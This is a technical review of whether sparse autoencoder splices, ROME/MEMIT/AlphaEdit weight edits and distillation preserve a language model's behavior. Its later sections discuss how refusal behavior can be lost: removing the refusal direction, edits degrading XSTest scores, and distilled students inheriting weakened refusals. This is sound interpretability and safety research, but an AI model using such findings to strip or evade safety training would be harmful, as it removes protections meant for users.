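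## Can a network use a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original?

A language model still works when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its residual stream at one depth, but it predicts text less well. In recent measurements on nine models, cross-entropy rose by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. Replacing several layers in sequence can raise it by more than one nat.

A small local error is less likely to preserve a network's behavior with an SAE than with rounding. A rounded layer adds a close approximation of its original output to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole stream with its reconstruction, so later layers lose whatever the SAE leaves out.

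### The training loss and the splice test

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list z is usually several times longer than x, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The standard training loss is

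L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the local reconstruction objective, and the second is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero.

This penalty also shrinks the features that remain. If the correct strength of a feature is 3 and λ is 0.4, the loss (3 − z)² + 0.4z is lowest at z = 2.8. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using TopK, an older design that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss needs only the squared error.

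In the splice test, a researcher replaces each token's activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the cross-entropy rises. Some studies also report the KL divergence from the original run.

### Within one family of SAEs, squared error is a good guide

The strongest evidence for the first view comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on models from the GPT-4 series. When they made the SAE larger but kept the number of active features fixed, squared error followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and splice cost. Under a power law, cutting squared error by a given percentage always cuts KL divergence by a fixed percentage. A researcher who only wants to know whether a larger SAE of the same kind will do less damage can therefore look at squared error alone.

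The power law does not carry over to other comparisons. At the same squared error, splicing in reconstructions from TopK SAEs raised the network's loss less than splicing in those from SAEs with other activation functions. The power law also did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features in a trained SAE.

The best fit to the squared error was a power law plus a constant, which suggests that even a very large SAE would leave some error.

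### Scores that hide the damage

Many papers report a splice result as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (C_zero − C_SAE) / (C_zero − C_original).

Here C_original is the model's normal cross-entropy, C_SAE is its cross-entropy with the SAE spliced in, and C_zero is its cross-entropy when the activation is replaced with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, which makes the denominator very large and almost any SAE look good. If the original model has a cross-entropy of 2.5 nats and the zeroed model 12.5, an SAE that adds 0.18 nats recovers 98.2% of the loss.

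Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But with this SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting this equivalent compute instead of the score.

The usual local score, the percentage of variance explained, can mislead for a different reason. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. Researchers call these values massive activations, and they attract attention from other tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all variance because of them. If w is the share of variance along this main direction, then

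unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

In Qwen2.5-7B, w is 99.888%. The SAE reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. It misses 33.0% of the variance in the other directions, but this adds only 0.00112 × 0.330 ≈ 0.0004 to the total unexplained fraction, so the SAE still explains 99.96% of the variance.

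Preprocessing can remove most of this distortion. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation before encoding it, and they miss almost the same share of variance whether or not the main direction is included. The same is true of two large public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

### Splice costs across nine models

Delisle and Tan also measured how much the loss increases when a reconstruction replaces the original activation, using SAEs with 64 active features at the middle layer of each model. They proposed a correction called a bypass, which subtracts the component of x along the main direction, lets the SAE reconstruct the rest, and adds the exact component back. The table shows the loss increases in nats on Wikipedia text.

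| Model | Variance unexplained, overall | Variance unexplained outside the main direction | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
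| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

In these tests, replacing the original with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity by 8% to 27%. For comparison, rounding every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its perplexity by 11%. Using the SAE's reconstruction at a single layer raised it by about 9%, although the text was prepared differently in the GPTQ and SAE tests.

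Explained variance does not predict which model will degrade most when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Gemma 2 9B degrades least even though its SAE leaves the most variance unexplained, while Qwen2.5-7B, whose SAE leaves the least unexplained, has the fourth-largest degradation. Excluding the main direction from the error calculation does not fix the ranking, because Pythia-70M then has the smallest error but the second-largest degradation.

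The bypass reduced the degradation from splicing in the reconstruction by 44% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 11% in the other models. Without the bypass, an SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the main direction whenever a token has massive activations, which leaves almost none for the rest of the activation.

Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on only 5 million tokens, while typical training runs use hundreds of millions or billions. Reconstructions from larger SAEs trained for longer would probably degrade the network's performance less.

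### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether squared error reflects how much an SAE reconstruction degrades a network's predictions. He replaced each activation in GPT-2 with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, so the two substitutes had equal squared error. The SAE reconstruction raised KL divergence and cross-entropy about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer.

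The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come only from errors adding up across the text. Correcting for shrinkage did not remove it either. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random point, and others did far more.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and got the same result, but argued that the random points made the comparison unfair. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A uniformly random error is spread across all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions, including many that the model barely uses. An SAE builds its reconstruction from directions that real activations use, so its errors tend to fall along those directions.

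Lee and Heimersheim therefore built more realistic errors by taking the difference between two unrelated activations and scaling it to the length of the SAE's error. An earlier attempt at a realistic comparison had moved the original activation toward another one. This subtracts part of the original, which is unusually harmful in itself, so they left the original out of the difference.

The new errors raised KL divergence by about as much as the SAE reconstructions did. The two increases were nearly equal at layer 6, but a gap of varying size remained at other layers.

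SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other realistic errors. But Gurnee's finding still counts against squared error as a measure, because errors of equal length differed severalfold in their effect, as the Jacobian rule predicts. It is also only weak evidence in an SAE's favor that its errors do as much harm as the difference between two unrelated activations. A training target that weighted errors by their effect should push them into directions that matter less.

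A network can use an SAE's reconstruction in place of the original if the SAE was trained on the model's output, at least when the error is of moderate size. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vector of such an SAE, KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

A related experiment suggests that reconstructions stay close to the region where real activations lie. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved an activation step by step toward a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. They attribute the small delay for reconstructions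 to lost information.

### What the SAE leaves out

If SAE errors came only from features that the SAE had not yet learned, a larger SAE would eventually remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by splitting the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + n.

The matrix B gives the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation, and n is the remainder. If an SAE always misses a direction, its error along that direction is a fixed multiple of the activation's component there, so B captures it. The remainder has to come from less regular errors, such as the SAE activating the wrong features.

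On SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Large SAEs also reconstructed poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

As the SAEs grew wider with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank. The remainder stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat at other layers. Both parts raised cross-entropy roughly in proportion to their size, so if this trend continues, making SAEs wider will reduce the increase in cross-entropy from splicing only up to a point.

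Engels and colleagues tried to shrink the remainder by searching for better feature strengths than the encoder's. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. They also suggest giving the SAE a small side channel that carries a few directions without a sparsity limit. Delisle and Tan's bypass is one such channel, with a single direction.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behavior, including behavior related to refusal, can survive a successful intervention on SAE features. They traced the surviving behavior to the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

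### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues dropped squared error from the training loss altogether. Their end-to-end SAE minimizes

L = KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs + φ Σ|zᵢ|,

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and the language model itself stays frozen. They also trained a version that tries to keep later layers close to their original states. The table compares SAEs with similar numbers of active features at layer 6 of GPT-2.

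| Training target | Active features | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the same layer | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| Model output | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| Model output and later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Over a wide range of sparsity levels, reconstructions from both end-to-end versions increased the network's loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE's did. To bring the increase down to about 0.145, the local SAE needed 69 active features, while the SAE trained on output alone needed 28. End-to-end training took more compute, but that does not seem to explain the difference, since training the local SAE on twice as much data or making it wider did not noticeably help.

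This is good evidence for the second view. Many of the local SAE's features represent parts of the activation that the model hardly uses for prediction.

### The same output from a different computation

An SAE trained only to match the model's output can do so without preserving the model's internal computation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the later layers add them to produce the output. If the original activation is (2, 1), the output is 3. An SAE that reconstructs it as (0, 3) gives the same output, so the KL divergence is zero. But a later layer that uses only the second coordinate, perhaps only when the prompt is about a certain topic, receives 3 instead of 1.

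Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They compared SAEs whose reconstructions raised the network's loss by similar amounts, and measured the error in the activations at every later layer. The SAE trained on output alone produced much higher error at all of these layers than the SAE trained on local reconstruction. Two SAEs trained on output alone from different random starting points also learned quite different features, so many sets of features can produce the same output.

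Matching the original model's outputs through a different computation is a serious problem for interpretability, which aims to learn how the original model works. It also matters for safety, because the match may fail on text unlike the training data. Comparing final outputs can't reveal the different computation, but other tests can, such as swapping layers between two models.

To keep the computation similar, Braun and colleagues added the squared hidden error at each later layer to the loss:

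L = KL divergence + φ Σ|zᵢ| + β × average over later layers k of ‖h′(k) − h(k)‖².

No such term applies to the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still discard whatever later layers don't use. In the late layers, hidden error fell nearly to the local SAE's level, and splicing in the reconstruction degraded the network's performance only slightly more than with the output target alone. The features also became consistent across random starting points, and they scored at least as high as the local SAE's features on an automated test of interpretability.

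Because the added terms are squared errors, they bring back some of the weakness of a local target. They reward the SAE for reproducing parts of the later states that have little effect on the output.

Local SAEs aren't always consistent either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. TopK SAEs varied more between random starting points than SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths. Braun and colleagues used the penalty, which may partly explain why their local SAEs agreed so well.

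Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to influence the output more strongly than ordinary ones, because the training target selects for influence. But when they pushed activations along individual feature directions, the features of the SAE trained only on output had the weakest effect of the three types. They suspect that these features point in more uniformly scattered directions. A small rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original therefore shows that the features work well together, but not that each one strongly affects the output.

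### A short correction at the end of training

End-to-end training may not be necessary for most of the gain. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a combined target for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL divergence).

The weight α is recalculated for every batch so that the two terms contribute equally. Without this, the balance would depend heavily on the model and layer, because the raw squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence.

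This short finetune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the spliced and original models. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data when the SAE had 40, 80 or 160 active features. With only 20, it did worse and was still improving when training ended.

Karvonen also tried placing small corrections after the SAE, which gave about 60% of the improvement from finetuning. Using both was only slightly better than finetuning alone. A very small adjustment to the SAE, limited to two directions, gave more than half the improvement. These results suggest that squared-error training leaves one simple error that many methods can fix, and that most of what the SAE learns from the local target is sound.

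This partly reconciles the first two views. Training on the local target finds a useful set of features, and a little information about the output then corrects how the SAE uses them. Even after this correction, half or more of the increase in the network's loss from splicing in the reconstruction remains.

A smaller increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction did not always make the features more useful. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, the finetune helped SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty isolate known concepts and separate related facts about a subject, but it made them worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier.

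### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and trained the language model to work with it, using small adapter matrices that change each weight matrix along only a few directions. They trained the adapters to minimize the KL divergence from the original model. On Gemma 2 models, training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted.

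They also measured how much splicing reduces the models' accuracy on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, with SAE | MMLU, with SAE and adapters | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with SAE | HellaSwag, with SAE and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 55.0% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
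| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 61.2% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.7% |

The adapters recovered between 26% and 45% of the lost accuracy. They also lowered the average cross-entropy, although the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

Training the adapters on KL divergence moved the states of later layers slightly closer to those of the original model, so it did not make the model compute its outputs in a different way here. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all later layers, which fits Karvonen's conclusion that the correctable error is simple.

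The drawback of the adapters is that they change the model the researcher is studying. Karvonen's finetune does not change the language model, and in his comparison it closed slightly more of the gap than the adapters did.

### Replacing several layers at once

Tracing how features in one layer affect features in another requires several SAEs in the model at once, which is much harder than using one. When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, its cross-entropy reached 7.83 nats, a perplexity of about 2,500. Training adapters with all seven in place lowered the cross-entropy to 2.78 nats, a perplexity of about 16.

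Every SAE after the first receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted. Training on clean activations does not expose an SAE to such inputs. Trained networks cancel part of the small errors that rounding introduces, but evidently not enough of the larger errors that SAEs introduce.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, address this by changing what each SAE has to reconstruct. Much of the residual stream at one layer is simply carried forward from earlier layers. They fit a linear map with an offset that predicts the state at one selected layer from the state at the one before it, and train the later SAE only on what the map misses:

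r = h(later) − (A h(earlier) + c).

To rebuild the full state, the method applies the map to the earlier reconstruction and adds the SAE's output.

On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers, this method explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78.0% to 86.4%, compared with 82.3% to 90.2%). It still had lower cross-entropy when each SAE read clean activations from an unaltered run of the model, so a researcher choosing by explained variance alone would have picked the worse substitute. With 320 active features per SAE, cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

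The figure of 2.398 makes replacing four layers look easier than it is. Each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, so if the SAEs read clean activations, the output depends only on the reconstruction at the last of the four layers, and earlier errors don't affect it. The comparison also isn't matched on the number of features, because ReSAE's last reconstruction draws on the features of all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own.

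The more realistic test gives each SAE the activations already altered by earlier replacements. On Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven layers replaced in sequence, cross-entropy rose by 0.743 to 1.093 nats with ReSAE, roughly half the increase of 1.591 to 2.371 nats with ordinary SAEs. Even with ReSAE, perplexity at least doubled. On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE did better in this test only with 160 or more active features per SAE, and ordinary SAEs did better with very few.

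### Do refusals survive a splice?

These splice tests measure how well a model predicts ordinary text or answers benchmark questions, not how often it refuses requests. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, were never trained to refuse. There appear to be no published direct measurements of how often a chat model refuses harmful requests with an SAE spliced in.

The closest evidence concerns the refusal direction. For *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chat data. The web-text SAE could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was coarse, and adding or removing it controlled refusals less well than adding or removing the direction itself. The chat-data SAE reconstructed the direction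 better and had better features for controlling refusal.

The training text matters because leaving out a feature that is rarely active in it barely raises the loss. Suppose that refusal makes up 1% of an activation's squared length and is active on 1 token in 10,000 of the training text. Leaving it out then adds only one millionth of the average squared length to the loss, so learning it would barely improve the SAE's score. Training the SAE to preserve the model's output would not help much either unless the text included refusals.

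Kissane and colleagues tested whether a few features could represent the refusal direction in one small model. Their preliminary results don't establish that a chat model would stop refusing if a reconstruction replaced its original activations. The reconstruction might still carry enough of that direction, spread over many features, for the model to refuse.

Splicing in an SAE could remove a model's refusals entirely, and the loss would be hard to spot among the damage researchers already expect. A splice lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by 5.1 points, while removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct lowered its score by only 0.8. Running Karvonen's finetune on 25 million tokens of chat data that included harmful requests would take little compute and would show whether output matching can restore refusals.

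## Can an edit to one layer leave the rest of the model's behavior alone?

An edit disturbs a network much less than an SAE splice does, because it changes one or a few weight matrices and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. A single edit usually leaves perplexity and benchmark scores almost unchanged. But thousands of edits to the same layers can ruin a model, and researchers found in 2024 that one badly computed edit could too.

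### Forcing one new pair into a layer

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in 2022. It edits the second weight matrix of one MLP layer and treats that matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that enters W when the model reads the subject of a fact, such as "Eiffel Tower". The value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that produces the new answer, then finds the matrix W + D that maps k exactly to v while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

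Let the columns of K be a sample of other keys, taken from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ. The total squared change in the layer's outputs on these keys is

‖DK‖² = tr(D C Dᵀ),

so C does the same job here as the Gram matrix in GPTQ. Let r = v − Wk be the change that the edit needs. Each row d of D has to satisfy dᵀk = (the matching entry of r) while making dᵀCd as small as possible. This is optimal brain surgeon's problem again, except that it fixes the output for one key instead of the value of one weight. By the same reasoning, d must be a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the condition on dᵀk fixes the multiple:

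D = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Every row of D is a multiple of the same vector, which is why the update has rank one.

Any other key k′ receives an unwanted change of

Dk′ = r × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

ROME minimizes the total of these squared changes over the sample. It does not limit the change for any single key, and the calculation excludes keys outside the sample.

### How a small denominator makes the update huge

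To make an edit work in varied contexts, ROME averages the subject's key over several random prefixes. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original code used this averaged key, k̄, in some places and the key from the bare prompt, kᵘ, in others. The code therefore computed

D = (v − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ).

The mix-up hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but if kᵘ is nearly perpendicular to C⁻¹k̄, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

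Suppose that C is the identity matrix, k̄ = (1, 0) and kᵘ = (0.01, 1). The denominator is 0.01, so D adds 100r to the output for every unit of a key's first coordinate. On the bare prompt, D adds 0.01 × 100r = r, which is the intended change, so the edit succeeds. On any other key whose first coordinate is 1, the layer's output changes by 100r. Using k̄ throughout makes the denominator 1 and reduces that change to r, but the bare prompt then receives only 0.01r, so the edit fails there.

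*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real models. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that ruined the model and 9.60 for ordinary edits. The average size of the numerator differed much less, at 169 for the ruinous edits and 80 for the ordinary ones. Dividing these averages gives an update about 500 times as large for the ruinous edits.

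Nearly all the edits that made GPT-2-XL and GPT-J 6B collapse had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal state is unlike that of any later token. A prefix moves the subject out of first place, so k̄, which is computed with prefixes, looks normal, while kᵘ, which is computed without them, does not. Llama 3 8B avoids the problem because its tokenizer puts a special token before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, the model collapsed too. They could not explain a few collapses in Llama 2 7B, where the subjects ended in a period.

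### An edit about China

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) checked this explanation on three new edits to GPT-2-XL. The denominator and the size of the update should each be around 10 for a harmless edit.

One edit made the model place Sri Lanka south of Australia, using a prompt that starts with the subject, which has more than one token. Perplexity stayed nearly the same, and the denominator and update size were in the normal range. Another edit changed the capital of Germany to Paris, using a prompt with the one-token subject in the middle. The denominator and update size were normal for this edit too.

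The third edit changed China's continent to Antarctica, with "China" as the first and only token of the subject. Perplexity rose 50-fold, and the denominator and update size were three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. With r-ROME, the corrected version by Gupta and colleagues, the same edit produced normal values for all three.

Even a harmless edit may not store a fact the way training does. When unedited GPT-2-XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" became its top prediction at layer 42. After Benz and colleagues changed the birthplace to Germany, the new answer was already the top prediction at layer 24.

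### What the repair fixes

r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J and combined three results into one score: success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases, and the survival of neighboring facts. The original code scored 57.5 and r-ROME 80.2.

The same repair on GPT-2-XL cut the worst perplexity after a single edit from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But as in the two-number example, most edits that used to ruin the model now had no effect. Yang and colleagues found that only 5% succeeded. Putting a random prefix before the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but users do not normally write prompts that way, and success on paraphrases was only 17%.

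These single-edit collapses are weaker evidence against local matching than they first appear, because the faulty code did not minimize ROME's own objective. Measuring the change in the layer's outputs on the sampled keys would have exposed the error. A better test is whether correctly computed edits do harm as they accumulate.

### Slow decline, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly edited the same model with the original ROME code. Nearly every edit succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. The model gradually lost earlier edits, neighboring facts and skill at language tasks before that point, when a single edit destroyed nearly all that remained.

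They called such edits disabling edits. A disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary one, and it did the same damage when it was the first edit to a fresh model. The mismatched keys account for this kind of collapse, and r-ROME prevents it, but the slow decline remains. With r-ROME, 80.6% of neighboring facts survived when each of 5,000 edits was made on a fresh copy of GPT-J, compared with 59.5% when all the edits were made on one copy. A fact counts as surviving if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

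We would expect a decline of this kind from the formula for Dk′. Each edit slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and if these changes are in unrelated directions, 1,000 edits cause about 1,000 times the squared error of one. ROME's objective also has no term that protects earlier edits.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers. In each layer it minimizes the error on the new pairs plus the change on sampled keys, so it fits the new facts only approximately. GPT-J collapsed in a similar way after about 1,400 MEMIT edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied the edit that triggered the collapse to a fresh copy of the model, it did no such damage, so with MEMIT the collapse depended on the earlier edits.

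### Smaller or better-aimed updates

MEMIT computes the change it needs at the last edited layer and gives each earlier layer a share. In Llama 3 8B, it edits layers 4 to 8, dividing the change by five at layer 4, by four at layer 5, and so on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that a vector computed for layer 8 may not suit layer 4. When they inserted each layer's share on its own, the share for the first edited layer raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.1, while a vector computed directly for that layer raised it by almost 1.

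This comparison is partly unfair, because MEMIT isn't designed to make the whole edit with a fifth of the change. But the two kinds of vector also became less similar farther from the last layer, which supports the objection. Li and colleagues' remedy, BLUE, computes separate changes for the first and last of these layers and doesn't edit the layers between them. Their theorem bounds the error in the weight update but not the harm to other behavior.

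*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make each update smaller. During a long series of edits to GPT-2-XL, the summed absolute weights of the edited layer grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed them by at most 0.27%. The proposed method keeps only the coordinates of the new value v that matter most for the new answer, and refits them with a penalty on their size. It preserved over 70% of general abilities in GPT-2-XL and Llama 3 8B. A smaller update limits the change on every input, including those that no sample covers, but the limit may still be too loose to preserve a particular behavior.

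### A guarantee for sampled facts

AlphaEdit offers a tight guarantee, but only for certain inputs. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They find the directions that these keys do not use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of zero, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. Projecting an update D in this way gives

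(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer's output on every sampled key stays the same, however large D is. Two further terms keep the update small and protect earlier edits.

In practice the equality is only approximate. The sample has several times as many keys as the layer has inputs, so few directions, if any, are completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01. The total squared change on the sampled keys can be as large as 0.01 times the squared size of the projected update, and this limit grows as edits accumulate.

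The table shows Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The edits come from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements.

| Method | Edits that succeed | Success on paraphrases | Neighboring facts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
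| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9% | 97.3% | 75.2% |

AlphaEdit did far better than plain MEMIT and kept Llama 3 8B's scores on six language tasks steady through 3,000 edits. But on neighboring facts, it lost more than half of the margin over random guessing. MEMIT with BLUE lost much less, even though it lacks AlphaEdit's guarantee of protecting 100,000 sampled facts. That guarantee did not extend to the neighboring facts, whose keys may lie partly outside the directions that the sample uses.

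The method also fails on some models. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original success rates but found that only 45% of edits to Gemma 2 2B succeeded. On a second set of questions, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. They blame a normalization step that rescales the MLP's output before it reaches the residual stream. That could explain the failed edits, but it explains the loss of unrelated facts less easily, because if an edit doesn't change an output, the rescaled output doesn't change either.

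### Scores that miss the damage

Under the usual test, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The faulty ROME update by construction makes exactly the intended change on the edited prompt, so it passes this test however badly it damages other outputs.

Locality scores are supposed to catch side effects by checking whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares two edits to GPT-2-XL that show how unreliable these scores can be. PIQA is a test of physical common sense on which random guessing scores 50%.

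| Edit | Locality score | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4 | 70.8% |
| Maker of Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 (perfect) | 6,274.7 | 54.6% |
| Home of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 (worst) | 68.4 | 70.8% |

The locality score was perfect for the ruined model and zero for the healthy one. The score is based on a few questions that need only a short completion, so a model can pass without being able to write a sentence.

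Averages also hide the damage. Single ROME edits from CounterFact raised perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B, less than 0.4% of the dataset for each model. The average success rate was 99.9% across 5,000 separate edits made to GPT-J with the faulty code.

Generated text can reveal problems that these scores miss. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, Suresh and Hariharan measured a 99% success rate, but the model's text was incoherent. A bug in the text-generation code caused some of the incoherence. Replacing that code fixed the unedited model's text but not the edited model's, and they could not determine whether the editing or another fault caused what remained.

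Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after each edit, which would detect a collapse. It might not detect that a model has stopped refusing requests, since removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed its cross-entropy.

### Refusals after thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan also tested safety behavior with XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. They applied up to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to each of four models and computed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, after every 1,000 edits.

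Llama 3 8B began with the highest XSTest score and held it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had also fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its MMLU score from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The XSTest drop was therefore part of a general collapse and is not evidence that editing harms refusals in particular.

The other three models changed little after an early drop or some small fluctuations, and all four ended with similar scores. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this kind of behavior may be less sensitive to editing than factual knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the scores had reached a floor. A model that responds to every prompt the same way gets a fixed score no matter how damaged it is, and GPT-2-XL and GPT-J had no safety training for editing to undo.

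A single F1 score also can't show whether a model has started to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. The first test after editing began came at 1,000 edits, so the results don't show how one edit, or a few dozen, would affect refusals.

Like GPTQ's calibration text, AlphaEdit's Wikipedia facts don't protect an input direction that only harmful requests activate. AlphaEdit also adds a risk, because its projection pushes updates into directions those facts don't use. Adding keys from harmful requests to K₀ would protect the layer's response to those requests but would leave fewer free directions for new facts.

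## Does matching a teacher carry over its safety behavior?

Matching a teacher does not reliably carry over its safety behavior. Students trained on a strong teacher's answers have complied with more harmful requests than comparable chat models, and students trained only on harmless answers from a teacher with weakened refusals have picked up that weakness. A distilled student often starts as a different network and has to learn the teacher's behavior through the training target, whereas an edited or quantized model starts as a copy of the original and already has most of its behavior.

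### Hidden layers, probabilities and written answers

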